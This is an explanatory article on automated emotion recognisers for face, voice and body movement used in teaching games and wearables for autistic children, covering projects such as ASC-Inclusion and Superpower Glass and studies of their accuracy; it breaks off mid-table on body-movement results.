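# Automated emotion recognition from face, voice and gesture as a teaching aid for autistic children

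## What these tools are and what they try to teach

Automated emotion recognition software infers a person's emotion, or at least the emotion the person is showing, from video of the face, the sound of the voice or the movement of the body. Since the early 2010s, researchers and a few companies have built such software into games and wearable devices for autistic children. They hope that practising with it will help children get better at reading other people's emotions, showing their own in a way others can read, or both.

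A recogniser is the software that infers emotion. The separate term avoids confusion, because psychologists also use "emotion recognition" to mean something a child does, so "emotion recognition improved" could describe either the software or the child.

### Autism and the two skills

The World Health Organization (WHO) fact sheet *Autism* (2025) describes autism as a diverse group of conditions related to how the brain develops. Autistic people have some difficulty with social interaction and communication. They may also attend closely to details, react unusually to sensations or find it hard to switch between activities. WHO estimates that about 1 in 127 people worldwide was autistic in 2021. Some autistic people live independently while others need lifelong care, and their intellectual ability ranges from profound impairment to well above average. A teaching tool that suits one autistic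 eight-year-old may therefore be useless to another.

The tools try to teach two skills. Emotion recognition is the ability to tell what others feel from face, voice, body and context. Emotional expression is the ability to show an emotion so that others can read it. Keating, Sowden‐Carvalho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mismatching Expressions* that trouble recognizing emotions is not a diagnostic feature of autism. Researchers have studied it for more than thirty years because they suspect it contributes to autistic people's social difficulties.

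### What emotion tests show

In the usual test of emotion recognition, a psychologist shows someone a photograph of a face and asks which word from a short list fits it. Yeung (2022), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of facial emotion recognition*, pooled 137 studies with 3,872 autistic and 4,044 non-autistic people. Of these studies, 102 used a labelling task like this one, and 124 used only still pictures. The autistic groups scored lower, by a standardised mean difference (SMD) of 0.68. An SMD is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the spread of scores, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Studies that find no difference are less likely to be published, and the gap shrank to 0.49 when Yeung corrected for signs of this bias.

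That difference is real, but the two groups' scores overlap a lot. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a gap of 0.49 standard deviations means that roughly three in ten autistic people do better than the average non-autistic person. Only 53% of the studies that compared overall performance found a significant deficit. The difficulty also doesn't seem specific to emotion. In studies that tested both, autistic people lagged about as much on other facial judgements, such as recognising who someone is, as on naming feelings. A programme that drills emotion words may therefore address only part of a broader difficulty with faces.

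Other channels give similar or larger gaps. For voices, *Emotional speech recognition in children with autism spectrum disorder* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2025) pooled 47 studies and found a gap of 0.71, or 0.61 when only the tone of voice carried the emotion. For body movement, *Difficulties in Emotion Recognition from Body Movements in Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Che and Zhou, 2025) found a gap of 0.96, but from only 12 studies. *Emotion recognition across visual and auditory modalities in autism spectrum disorder* (Leung, Sin and colleagues, 2022) combined 72 papers on faces, voices and music. It found a gap of 0.77 for a composite score over six emotions, while the gaps for single emotions ranged from 0.23 for surprise to 0.47 for fear and sadness. Some of this reflects differences in general ability between the groups. In studies that matched participants on IQ, the gap for fear fell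 from 0.47 to 0.25, although the composite gap hardly changed.

For children and adolescents, Masoomi, Saeidi and colleagues (2025) combined 13 studies in *Emotion recognition deficits in children and adolescents with autism spectrum disorder* and found an SMD of 1.29. That would be a very large difference, but it should be treated with caution because much of it came from one study, in which 15 autistic children averaged 4.3 on a test where the non-autistic children averaged 31. Without that study, the SMD is 0.77. In another of the 13, autistic adolescents judged 81% of children's faces correctly, compared with 84% for their non-autistic peers. A single number seems unlikely to describe both samples. Masoomi and colleagues also found that autistic participants took longer to answer (SMD 0.50), which may matter as much as accuracy because conversation requires quick responses.

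How the gap changes with age is unclear. Leung and colleagues found a wider composite gap in studies of older participants. However, *Intact but Protracted Facial and Prosodic Emotion Recognition Among Autistic Adults* tested a large cohort on faces and voices and found that autistic adults recognised the emotions but needed more time.

All of these are laboratory tests. Yeung states that "impairment" in the review means poor performance on such tests, not problems in real life. *Intact but Protracted Facial and Prosodic Emotion Recognition Among Autistic Adults* cites earlier research in which autistic people's laboratory scores correlated with their everyday social functioning. That correlation does not show whether raising a child's test score would change how the child gets on with others in the playground.

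Connie Kasari, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, doubts that naming emotions is the right skill to teach. She told Furfaro (2019), in *Tech firm's 'Superpower Glass' for autism not so super, experts say*, that most autistic children can already do it; "what they don't understand is how to take the emotion from the ..." and what to do about it. She could be right even though autistic children score lower on average, because a moderate gap between groups is compatible with most children in the lower group managing well. One result on voices also gives her some support. Chen and colleagues found autistic children only slightly behind when a speaker's words and tone agreed, by 0.22, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. The gap was 0.80 when words and tone conflicted and the child had to weigh one against the other. But the children also had trouble with tone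 alone, and a naming exercise might help with that. Kasari's objection probably holds for many autistic children but not all, and a tool that teaches names has most to offer the children who do have trouble naming emotions.

There is less evidence on expression. *People with autism sometimes give ambiguous looks* (DeWeerdt, 2019) reports on a pooled analysis of 39 studies with 684 autistic people, led by Elina Birmingham of Simon Fraser University. Autistic people smiled and frowned about as strongly as others did, but less often and for less time. Observers also more often found their expressions odd or hard to interpret, though it is disputed whether the problem lies with the expressions or the observers. The differences were largest for spontaneous expressions and smaller for those made on request. This is a problem for game designers, because a game that tells a child to look angry gives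 practice in expressions made on request.

### From Mind Reading to ASC-Inclusion

Software for teaching emotions is older than the automated recognisers. In 2004, Simon Baron-Cohen's group at the Autism Research Centre in Cambridge released *Mind Reading*, an interactive guide on DVD that covers 412 emotions and mental states, sorted into 24 groups and six developmental levels. This orderly design reflects Baron-Cohen's theory that autistic people tend to be strong "systemisers", people who like and understand things that follow rules, and that teaching should use this strength. The same idea shaped *The Transporters*, an animated series for younger children and for those with significant learning difficulties. *Transported to a World of Emotion*, by Baron-Cohen, Golan and colleagues, argued that autistic children would much prefer vehicles that can only run back and forth along a track,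 so the series has eight of them. Baron-Cohen, Golan and Ashwin (2011) explain in *The Transporters* that the makers grafted the faces of real actors onto the vehicles and set them in small social stories.

Both products had encouraging early results. In The Psychologist, the Cambridge team reported significant gains in emotion recognition among people who used *Mind Reading* for two hours a week over ten weeks. Golan, Ashwin and colleagues, in *Enhancing emotion recognition in children with autism spectrum conditions*, tested 20 children aged four to seven before and after four weeks of watching *The Transporters* daily, and the children improved. But the systemising argument also points to a limitation, because the predictability and lack of social demands that make a computer a comfortable place to learn are missing when dealing with other people. According to Schuller, Marchi and colleagues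 (2014), in *The state of play of ASC-Inclusion*, adults who used *Mind Reading* carried little of what they learned over to new material, although children aged 8 to 11 did better.

Schuller and colleagues also noted that most earlier programs dealt with faces, few paid attention to voices or gestures, and none that they could find taught children to express emotions. ASC-Inclusion (the letters stand for "autism spectrum conditions"), a European research project coordinated by the Technical University of Munich, set out to fill these gaps. It ran from November 2011 to December 2014 with about €2.5 million from the EU, according to the project record *ASC-Inclusion*. The EU's own description, CORDIS's *ICT for smart and personalised inclusion*, repeats almost word for word the Cambridge rationale that autistic people often do well with closed, rule-based systems such as computers.

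In *The ASC-Inclusion Perceptual Serious Gaming Platform for Autistic Children*, Marchi, Schuller and colleagues describe a serious game, meaning one built to teach, for children aged 5 to 10 to play at home. The child plays a young researcher who studies human behaviour at a virtual research camp in a jungle. The game has 47 lessons on 12 emotions. The child earns virtual coins by finishing lessons and practice games, and spends them on an avatar, a virtual home or games with no lesson in them. A webcam and a microphone feed software that recognises emotion from the child's face, voice and body. The game later went into clinical trials under the name EmotiPlay.

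### Three designs under one name

The term "emotion recognition game" covers at least three kinds of game, and ASC-Inclusion contains two of them.

A clip-based game has no recogniser. In the "Robot training mission", one of the practice games in the jungle camp, the child watches a short video of someone expressing an emotion through body language. A group of cartoon robots each offer an answer, and the child picks the ones that got it right. The game's makers knew the answer to every clip in advance, so the software only has to check which robots the child clicked. *Mind Reading* and *The Transporters* also teach from recorded material and do not watch the child.

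In an expression game, the recogniser rates the child's own expression of an emotion. ASC-Inclusion ends each learning unit with one, designed as a board-game race. The child has to express an emotion by face, voice or body, and the child's robot moves forward one square if the recogniser rates the attempt as good enough. Nobody has labelled the attempt beforehand, so the child's progress depends on a rating that may be wrong.

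An emotion-naming device reads the emotions of someone other than the child. Superpower Glass, the product Kasari was commenting on, runs on Google Glass, a computer worn like spectacles. The child wears it while playing with a parent or therapist. When the adult shows an emotion, a matching emoji appears on the glasses and a robotic voice names the emotion, as Furfaro describes.

What a trial can show depends on which kind of tool it tested. A good trial of a clip-based game supports teaching from clips but has no bearing on recognisers, because the game doesn't use one. Emotion-naming devices and expression games both depend on recognisers, but they give practice in different skills. Their errors also do different harm, because the glasses may give the wrong name to a mother's expression, while the game may reject a good smile. A platform like ASC-Inclusion is the hardest to evaluate because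 it combines several methods. If a child improves after eight weeks of using it, the cause may be the lessons, the clips, the expression game or the parent who sat alongside, and a comparison with children who had no game cannot separate these.

### How a recogniser learns

The makers of an emotion recogniser collect examples, label each one with an emotion, and have a program search for a rule that predicts the labels from the examples, so nobody has to write down what anger looks like.

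The body-movement recogniser in ASC-Inclusion is a small example of this. Schuller and colleagues had 15 people stand in front of a Microsoft Kinect, a camera that also senses depth, and use their bodies to act out emotions from a list of six: happiness, anger, sadness, disgust, fear and surprise. The researchers picked out the most typical gestures for each emotion from the video by hand, and sixty judges then labelled ten clips each. Software turned the movements into numbers, such as the amount of energy in the hands and head, how far the upper body leaned, and how open the posture was. A support vector machine, a standard learning method, was used to find the boundaries in those numbers that best separated clips with different labels. When a child moves in front of the camera, the software computes the same numbers and reports which side of the boundaries they fall on.

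A reference label is the answer that counts as correct for an example. It usually comes from human raters or from the emotion that an actor was told to show. A recogniser is trained on these labels and not on what the person in the clip felt, so it can at most learn to agree with the labels. It also depends on the range of its examples. If the researchers keep only the most typical gestures, the program isn't trained on the half-hearted and ambiguous ones, many of which a child will produce at home. For the voice, the project did record 60 children, both autistic and non-autistic, speaking sentences in English, Hebrew and Swedish.

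### Five links from camera to daily life

Suppose a girl is playing the expression game at home and the game asks her to look surprised. Five things now have to go right in turn:

1. **Signal.** The webcam has to capture her face well enough to work with, in whatever light the living room has.
2. **Reading.** The recogniser has to turn that picture into the right verdict.
3. **Feedback.** The game has to turn the verdict into something she can understand and act on.
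4. **Learning.** She has to get better at the skill itself, and still be better some time after she stops playing.
5. **Transfer.** The improvement has to carry over to people and situations that were not part of the game, such as her brother at dinner.

If any step fails, the tool does not serve its purpose. If the child turns away from the window and her face falls into shadow, even the best recogniser cannot read her expression. If it marks a good expression as a bad one, she may stop using one her brother would have understood. A correct verdict of "not surprised" helps little if she cannot tell whether the problem was her eyebrows or her mouth. She may also learn a wide-eyed grimace that wins the race every time but would puzzle anyone at the table.

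Superpower Glass starts with the other person's face, which its camera has to capture while both people move around. The child is meant to learn to read that face without the glasses.

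## How software reads a child's face

In the ASC-Inclusion game, a webcam films the child, and software from the University of Cambridge finds the face, detects which muscles have moved, and matches those movements to an emotion. Many newer recognisers identify the emotion directly from the picture, without the muscle step. Most recognisers do well when a child poses a clear expression for the camera, and much worse when children talk, laugh and move about.

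### From webcam to emotion

The software first searches each video frame for a region that looks like a face. A tracker then places points on features such as the eyebrows, eyes, mouth and jaw, and follows them from frame to frame. The tracker uses both the usual appearance of the skin around each point and the arrangements of points that a human face can form. If one corner of the mouth is blurred, the other points still limit where it can be. Marchi and colleagues describe several versions of this tracker, which the Cambridge group later released to the public as OpenFace.

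Next, the software reduces the face to a list of numbers, called features. Marchi and colleagues report 34 features. For the following step, they cite a detector that Baltrušaitis, Mahmoud and Robinson describe in *Cross-dataset learning and person-specific normalisation for automatic Action Unit detection*. It uses 1,606 features, so the game probably ran on a smaller version. The published detector scales and rotates every face to the same size and position. It then records where the tracked points lie and how strongly edges run in each direction within each small patch of the picture, so a crease beside the nose changes the numbers for that patch.

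The software uses the features to infer action units, each of which is one visible muscle movement, such as raising the inner brow, in the standard coding system for faces. A support vector machine, the boundary-finding method that the project also used for body movement, classifies each action unit as present or absent. Support vector regression estimates its strength, using a formula fitted to examples that human coders have graded. The researchers chose the simplest form of both methods because more complex ones were slower to train and no more accurate. Baltrušaitis and colleagues' detector processes 20 to 30 frames a second on an ordinary computer, fast enough to react while a child is still holding an expression.

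In the last stage, the software uses the action units to infer one of the same six emotions as the project's body-movement recogniser. It also places the face on two scales: valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which runs from calm to excited. Marchi and colleagues found the two scales useful for illustration but too coarse for precise interpretation. Anger and fear, for example, are both unpleasant and high in arousal. The six labels are also rather coarse for a game that teaches 12 emotions.

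### Scoring an imitation

ASC-Inclusion also has a teaching tool in which the child picks an emotion and then a video of someone expressing it. Two moving bar graphs show the action units in the video and in the child's own face. The child presses "Record" and either expresses the emotion in any way they like or copies the person in the video exactly. The tool scores these two tasks differently.

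If the task is to show the emotion, the tool works out how often each action unit appeared in the whole recording and how strong it was. It then compares the results with those for the target emotion, regardless of the order of the movements.

The order does matter when a child is copying the video exactly, but no child moves at exactly the same speed as the video. The tool therefore uses dynamic time warping, a method for comparing two sequences that run at different speeds. It can pair one frame with several frames of the other recording, as long as the frames stay in order, and it looks for the pairing with the smallest total difference.

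Suppose the corners of the mouth rise with strengths 0, 1, 3, 1 over four frames of the video, and 0, 0, 1, 2, 1 over five frames of the child's attempt. Comparing the first four frames one by one gives differences of 0, 1, 2 and 1, which total 4, mostly because the child started a frame late. The child's fifth frame is left unmatched. Time warping instead fills in a table in which each cell pairs one frame of the video with one frame of the attempt. The cell contains the difference between its two frames, plus the smallest total among the neighbouring cells to the left, above, and diagonally above left.

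| | Child: 0 | Child: 0 | Child: 1 | Child: 2 | Child: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Video: 0** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **Video: 1** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Video: 3** | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **Video: 1** | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The bottom right cell contains the answer, 1. The best pairing matches the first frame of the video with both of the child's zeros, and the remaining frames one to one. The late start adds nothing to the difference, which comes entirely from the peak, where the child reached 2 instead of 3. With several action units, the tool adds up their differences and uses a single pairing for the whole face. A child who smiles on time but raises their eyebrows late therefore loses points.

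The summary method would instead average the strength of the movement, giving 0.8 for the same attempt by the child and 1.25 for the video. The child's average would stay the same if the movement ran backwards.

The tool also contains a classifier for 18 complex emotions, which Adams and Robinson describe in *Expression training for complex emotions using facial expressions and head movements*. Marchi and colleagues cite a test of its accuracy on 181 acted videos, in which it chose the right emotion 47% of the time, according to Adams and Robinson's *Automated recognition of complex categorical emotions from facial expressions and head motions*. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time, so this is a respectable result for a hard problem. But the classifier was still wrong more than half the time, even though the actors were trying to be clear. Exact copying avoids this weakness because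 it compares action units directly instead of naming an emotion, although it still depends on detecting the action units correctly.

### Neural networks

Most current recognisers are neural networks, which pass the picture through many layers of simple calculations. During training, a program adjusts millions of numbers inside those layers until the outputs match the labels on the example pictures. After training, the earlier layers compute features and the last layer converts them into an emotion label, so nobody has to specify in advance which features matter, such as a crease beside the nose.

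Unlike a list of action units, an emotion label alone doesn't show the child what to change in their expression. Some networks, such as OpenFace 3.0, output both.

### Accuracy on children

Hallmen, Kampa and André (2026) report the largest recent test on children's faces in *Whose Face Is It Anyway?*. They ran five openly available networks, including OpenFace 3.0, on four sets of children's photographs and two sets of videos. Developers had trained all five networks almost entirely on adults. On studio photographs of children posing, four networks labelled 89% to 96% correctly and the fifth labelled 66% correctly. All five scored lower, between 49% and 64%, on CAFE, a more varied set of 1,192 photographs of children aged two to eight.

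Spontaneous video was harder still. In one set of clips, a program that always answered "happy" would have been right 34% of the time, and the five networks scored between 30% and 42%. Hallmen and colleagues explain that the children moved and talked, most frames were neutral or in between expressions, and the networks judged single frames although each label applied to a whole clip. This result is more relevant to a game or a pair of glasses than the studio scores are.

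Open mouths caused many of the errors. On CAFE, the networks were right about 69% of faces with closed mouths but only 46% of those with open mouths. Different mixes of emotions in the two groups explained part of this gap, but 10 to 21 percentage points remained after correcting for that. When the networks mislabelled an open-mouthed face, they usually chose "surprise", probably because the adults in the training pictures seldom opened their mouths for any other emotion. The networks also labelled 56% of frightened faces as surprised and only 38% as frightened. Accuracy was lower for South Asian children too, although there were only ten of them.

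Valence scores were also less accurate on new material. For EmoNet, one of the five networks, agreement with human ratings (1 is perfect) fell from 0.68 on familiar material to 0.22 on children. It fell to 0.21 on adults filmed in unfamiliar conditions, so the change of conditions seems a more likely cause than the age of the faces.

Training on more pictures of children makes the software more accurate. Washington, Kalantarian and colleagues (2022), in *Improved Digital Therapy for Developmental Pediatrics Using Domain-Specific Artificial Intelligence*, collected such pictures through *Guess What?*, a charades game for phones. A parent holds the phone to their forehead with the camera facing the child, and guesses what the child is acting out. The team trained a network on 39,968 labelled frames from the game and on public sets of pictures, then tested it on CAFE. It scored 66.9% when every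 emotion counted equally, compared with 52.5% for a network trained on the public pictures alone. Hallmen and colleagues point out that untrained adults average about 66% on CAFE, so some of the remaining errors probably come from photographs that people also disagree about.

Even this collection had few examples of some emotions. It contained 16,055 neutral frames and 13,332 happy ones, but only 643 angry ones, from 28 children. Children playing charades with a parent are mostly having fun, so angry faces are hard to collect that way.

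### Adjusting to a group or to one child

Hallmen and colleagues found that the networks already computed useful features from children's faces. The problem was mainly in the last layer, which turned those features into the wrong labels. When they retrained only that layer on pictures of both adults and children, accuracy on CAFE rose from about 60% to between 81% and 87% for children whose pictures were not used in training. Pictures of 10 to 25 children were enough for most of the gain.

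But the improvement did not carry over to other collections. When Hallmen and colleagues retrained the layer on three sets of photographs and tested it on the fourth, the average gain was at most 5 percentage points, and two of the five networks got worse. To get this benefit, a company would have to collect labelled pictures of the children who will use its product, filmed the way the product will film them.

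Software can also calibrate to the individual. Some people look as if they are frowning or smiling even at rest, so Baltrušaitis and colleagues estimated each person's neutral face and measured movement relative to it. They took the median of the person's features over a whole video, assuming that most frames are neutral. This greatly improved detection of some action units. On one set of videos, the score for detecting a raised chin rose from 0.15 to 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On another set, in which neutral faces were less common, calibration sometimes made detection worse. An expression game may have the same problem because it asks for one expression after another. When researchers labelled frames from *Guess What?*, only 54% of the usable ones were neutral.

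Piazzalunga, Molino and colleagues (2023), in *Development and Validation of an iPad-based Serious Game for Emotion Recognition*, calibrated their game to each player's own expressions of emotion. The game uses the iPad's depth camera to represent the face as 52 numbers. Each player makes every expression three times, and the game stores the average for each expression. It then gives each new expression the label of the closest stored average. With seven emotions to choose from, the game chose the right label 78% of the time for 20 adults but 45% of the time for 17 primary school children, whom the researchers do not describe as autistic.

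A method without calibration, trained on the adults, reached 50% on the children. I would not rely much on that score, because the same method scored only 26% in checks on the adults, and it is odd for software trained on adults to do twice as well on children. The calibrated and uncalibrated scores also come from different parts of the game, so comparing them does not show that calibration is unnecessary.

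Storing a child's own expressions creates a deeper problem for teaching. If a boy's angry face looks puzzled to everyone else, the game stores it as his example of anger and rewards him for repeating it. The game can then measure whether he is consistent, but not whether other people would understand him. A neutral baseline avoids this because it corrects only for the resting face.

### Accuracy on autistic children

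Kalantarian, Jedoui and colleagues (2020), in *The Performance of Emotion Classifiers for Children With Parent-Reported Autism*, tested commercial recognisers from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Sighthound on videos of 21 autistic children playing *Guess What?*. Two people labelled frames from the videos, and the test used only the 2,602 frames on which they agreed. Sighthound's product did best, classifying about 60% of these frames correctly, which is only slightly better than the 54% it would have scored by answering "neutral" every time.

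| Label from the two raters | Frames | Correct, worst to best product |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1,393 | 49–65% |
| Happy | 864 | 63–82% |
| Surprised | 165 | 48–57% |
| Disgusted | 69 | 0–14% |
| Sad | 60 | 17–33% |
| Angry | 51 | 6–12% |

Google's product had no category for neutral or disgusted faces. With the six categories weighted equally, the other three products averaged 37% to 39%. A game built on any of them would have accepted most smiles and rejected nearly every angry face.

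The test dates from 2020, so its scores may not reflect how well current software performs. It is also unclear how much autism contributed to the errors, because Kalantarian and colleagues had no non-autistic comparison group, and Hallmen and colleagues later showed that recognisers trained on adults have trouble with children in general.

*Sensor-Based Technology for Social Information Processing in Autism* (Kowallik and Schweinberger, 2019) describes an even smaller study, in which three autistic children copied a robot's facial expressions. The robot recognised about half of the copies correctly, and it could praise the child only when it did. Three children are too few to establish an error rate, but the study shows that a child could copy an expression correctly and get no response.

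More recent work has not filled the gap. Bhattacharjee, Srinet and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Deep Learning Framework for Emotion Recognition in Children with Autism*, filmed 15 autistic children aged 6 to 10 while a small humanoid robot called their names, and trained a network on 48,891 frames. The training labels came from two existing recognisers, both trained on the same public set of pictures, so the network learns to reproduce their labels, including any mistakes they share. The team also reduced the weight of "neutral" by 30% because recognisers tend to overuse it. But in the frames from *Guess What?*, the commercial products missed between a third and a half of the neutral faces, so it isn't clear that this correction brings the labels closer to those a person would choose.

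The wider literature has a similar weakness. In *Sensing technologies and machine learning methods for emotion recognition in autism*, Banos, Comas-González and colleagues (2024) reviewed 65 studies, 41 of which relied on facial expressions. Six of the 65 included only people without autism, and another 21 did not describe their participants' condition precisely, so there is no good current figure for how accurately software reads autistic children's faces. The best guide to today's recognisers is the 2026 audit by Hallmen and colleagues, but they do not describe any of their six collections as showing autistic children.

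### Movement, hands and unusual expressions

Sometimes the software produces no reading. Gyori, Borsos and colleagues (2016), in *Data quality as a bottleneck*, filmed 10 autistic and 10 non-autistic children of kindergarten age playing a computer game, and analysed the recordings with FaceReader, a commercial recogniser. It gave a usable reading 68% of the time. In about 10% of attempts it could not find the face, and in another 22% it found the face but could not fit an emotion to it. The two groups did not differ significantly, but with only ten children in each, the study could have detected only a large difference.

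FaceReader also did much worse than average for some children. For one child, it produced usable readings only 7.5% of the time, and the recordings showed that this child kept turning towards the parent or the experimenter. That is good behavior in a game meant to encourage social contact, but the software loses the face when it happens.

Kalantarian and colleagues lost data in a similar way. They reviewed 5,418 frames and kept 2,602, excluding most of the others because the image was blurred or the child was out of the frame. Their accuracy figures therefore cover only the better half of the frames, while a game used at home has to process all of them.

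Hands covering part of the face can cause errors even when the child sits still. Kalantarian and colleagues show two similar frames of a girl whom both raters labelled as happy. All four products agreed when her face was clear, but most got it wrong when her hands covered part of it. The Cambridge group had built a version of its tracker that can follow a face partly hidden by a hand.

Errors caused by unusual expressions are harder to fix, because the software has to learn from people who make those expressions. Kowallik and Schweinberger describe a recogniser, built by other researchers for autistic young adults, that used facial expression, gaze and head movement to identify states such as anxiety and engagement. It worked well for autistic participants but less well for non-autistic ones, the reverse of the usual problem. This suggests that a recogniser for autistic children should learn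 from autistic children. For the face alone, nobody seems to have tested that directly by training the same software with and without data from them.

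## How software reads voice and body movement and combines the three

When a child turns away from the webcam, software can't read the face, but a microphone picks up the child's voice and a camera can still follow the arms and shoulders. Voice software distinguishes excited speech from calm speech fairly well, but it is poor at naming the emotion. With adult actors, body-movement software has matched the average score of people who saw only a moving stick figure. It is unclear whether combining the channels helps with autistic children, because developers rarely compare a combined recogniser with its best single channel on the same recordings.

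Researchers have studied voice and movement much less than the face. Of the 65 studies that Banos and colleagues reviewed, ten used speech, three used body movement and eight combined several kinds of data.

### From a voice to a list of numbers

Pitch, loudness and speech rate are the easiest qualities of a voice to explain to a child. Pitch is how high or low the voice sounds. It depends on how often the vocal folds open and close, so the software measures how long the sound wave takes to repeat. If the wave repeats every four milliseconds, the pitch is 250 cycles a second. Loudness comes from the strength of the wave, and speech rate is roughly the number of syllables a second. Marchi and colleagues based the corrective voice feedback in ASC-Inclusion on these three qualities and the variation in pitch.

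The software uses far more measurements than that to classify an emotion. The Munich group's open-source program openSMILE cuts a recording into very short slices and takes up to 65 measurements in each. These include pitch, loudness, the balance between low and high frequencies, and small irregularities in the vibration that make a voice sound rough. The program also records how fast each measurement changes, which doubles the number to 130. Longer sentences have more slices, so the program summarises each measurement over the whole sentence, using statistics such as the average and the spread. This produces 6,373 numbers for every sentence, whatever its length.

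Some children have higher or louder voices than others. To account for this, Marchi, Schuller and colleagues (2015), in *Typicality and emotion in the voice of children with autism spectrum condition*, rescaled every feature separately for each child by subtracting the child's average and dividing by the child's standard deviation. Suppose a girl's pitch averages 300 cycles a second with a standard deviation of 40, and a boy's averages 240 with a standard deviation of 20. A sentence at 340 from her and one at 260 from him both become +1. As with measuring a face against its resting state, the software first needs a range of recordings from each child.

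Rescaling could also cause problems in a teaching game. If a boy speaks in a nearly flat voice, dividing by his very small standard deviation magnifies variations that a listener would hardly notice. The recogniser might then accept his attempt to sound angry even though his classmates would hear no anger in it.

After rescaling, a support vector machine classifies each sentence, as it does for faces. It also gives a confidence score, which increases with the sentence's distance from the nearest boundary between emotions.

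### Accuracy on autistic children's voices

The recordings for this test came from about 25 autistic and 30 non-autistic children aged 5 to 11, who spoke English, Swedish or Hebrew. An examiner visited each child at home, read out short stories and asked the child to imagine being the main character. The microphone stood about 20 centimetres in front of the child. The stories were meant to bring out eight emotional states (happy, sad, angry, surprised, afraid, ashamed, proud and calm) and a neutral voice. Two clinicians at each site annotated the results. The autistic children supplied 798 recordings and the non-autistic children 1,079.

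The team trained a separate recogniser for each language, using only the non-autistic children. They tested it on each non-autistic child in turn, after leaving that child out of the training, and then on the autistic children.

They scored it by unweighted average recall (UAR), the share of examples recognised correctly in each class, averaged with every class counting equally. If 90 recordings are happy and 10 are sad, a program that always answers "happy" is right 90% of the time, but its UAR is 50%, the average of 100% for happy and 0% for sad. The averages over the three languages were as follows.

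| Task | Non-autistic children | Autistic children | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine emotions | 49.8% | 43.9% | 11.1% |
| Valence: unpleasant or pleasant | 69.1% | 63.9% | 50% |
| Arousal: calm or excited | 80.1% | 74.8% | 50% |

The scores for nine emotions are far above chance, but this recogniser would mislabel more than half of the autistic children's sentences in a game that used all nine equally often.

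Arousal is the easiest of the three tasks, probably because people tend to speak louder, higher and faster when they are excited. Valence is harder because a delighted shout and a furious one sound similar in many ways. When Marchi and colleagues replaced the large feature set with one based on only 18 expert-chosen measurements, the arousal score for English-speaking non-autistic children fell only slightly, from 81.9% to 79.6%, while the score for nine emotions fell from 51.3% to 38.5%. Identifying a particular emotion seems to depend on details of the sound that would be very hard to explain to a young child.

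The autistic children's scores were five to six percentage points lower than the other children's. Marchi and colleagues call this difference quite small and infer that what the software learns from non-autistic voices carries over to some extent. That seems a fair reading, but the cause of the remaining gap is uncertain. The autistic children may express emotions differently, or the software may have needed training examples from them. The groups also differed in age and sex. In Sweden, all nine autistic children were boys, with an average age of 9.1, while the comparison group had six girls and five boys, with an average age of 6.8. The arousal gap was about nine points in Swedish and only two in English, so I hesitate to attribute the whole gap to autism.

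The same imbalance complicates another of their results. Their software distinguished autistic from non-autistic children by voice with a UAR of 78% to 86%, depending on the language, but it may have relied partly on differences between the voices of nine-year-old boys and those of a younger group of boys and girls.

The scores would probably be lower in ordinary use. Marchi and colleagues tried four settings of the classifier and reported the best result, which tends to inflate scores when there are so few children. The examiner also prepared each recording with some care, whereas a child playing alone may mumble, sit far from the laptop or have a television on in the background.

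### From a camera to a moving skeleton

To read body movement, the software first estimates the positions of the main joints from a Kinect's depth readings. The result is a stick figure, usually called a skeleton, that moves with the player. Researchers at the University of Genoa developed the ASC-Inclusion system, which mainly tracks the head, shoulders, elbows, hands and torso.

Many families do not own a depth camera. *Recent developments and results of ASC-Inclusion*, by Schuller, Marchi and colleagues, describes a second version for ordinary webcams that uses only the features a flat picture can supply. An arm pointing straight at a webcam looks short, so some information about posture is bound to be missing.

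The software then calculates features from the skeleton. Piana, Staglianò and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Body Gesture Representation for Automatic Emotion Recognition*, list 86 of them. The simplest is the speed of a joint, which follows from how far it has moved since the previous frame. Speed also goes into a formula for the energy of the whole movement:

E = ½ (m₁v₁² + m₂v₂² + … )

Here v is the speed of a joint and m is the estimated mass of that part of the body. Because the formula squares the speed, doubling a gesture's speed quadruples its energy. Anger, joy and terror tend to produce the most energetic movements, and sadness and boredom the least.

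Contraction describes how much space a person takes up. The software draws one box around the torso and another around all the joints, then divides the first box's volume by the second's. Suppose a boy's torso box holds 40 litres. If he keeps his arms close to his sides, the outer box might hold 100 litres, giving a contraction of 0.4. If he throws his arms wide, it might hold 400 litres, and contraction falls to 0.1. In the recordings of adults, sad postures were the most contracted, while angry and happy ones were mostly open.

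The smoothness of a hand movement depends on how sharply its path bends and how much its speed varies. Calm people tend to move more smoothly than frightened or angry people. Other features measure symmetry, leaning and how regularly a movement repeats.

The next difficulty is that gestures vary in length. The program cuts the recording wherever the energy drops, since people tend to pause between gestures, and then makes a histogram of each feature. For contraction, it divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and counts the frames in each, so a one-second gesture and a four-second gesture produce lists of the same length. The histogram doesn't record the order of the frames, so a child who opens her arms and a child who closes them can have the same histogram for contraction. The software has to use other features, such as the direction of movement, to separate them.

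The 2016 version by Piana and colleagues adds a step that learns which patterns recur in the histograms. It represents each histogram as a mixture of a few typical patterns, for example 0.7 of a pattern for wide, open postures plus 0.3 of a pattern for half-open ones. The software learns both the patterns and the amounts from the examples, by making this quantity as small as possible:

‖H − DU‖² + τ‖U‖₁

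H contains the histograms, D the typical patterns and U the amounts. The first term measures how badly the mixtures reproduce the real histograms. The second grows with the amounts, which pushes most of them to zero, and τ sets how strongly. Without the second term, the software could fit the quirks of every gesture by mixing many patterns. Limiting the mixtures to a few patterns makes two people who act out anger in slightly different ways more likely to end up with similar mixtures, which helps when there are few examples.

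Finally, a linear support vector machine classifies the gesture. An earlier version of the system used a separate boundary for each pair of emotions (15 for six emotions) and combined the results into one label.

### Accuracy on body movement

In the main published test, Piana, Staglianò and colleagues (*Real-time Automatic Emotion Recognition from Body Gestures*, 2014) recorded 12 actors aged 24 to 60. Each actor expressed six emotions with the body, repeating each one several times, and said which emotion they intended. The team also showed moving skeletons from these recordings to 60 other people, who guessed the emotion without seeing a face.

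The software correctly labelled 61.3% of 579 Kinect gestures by actors who were not in its training data. The human judges averaged 61.9%. These averages support Piana and colleagues' conclusion that the system is as accurate as people, but the results for individual emotions do not.

| Emotion | Software correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|
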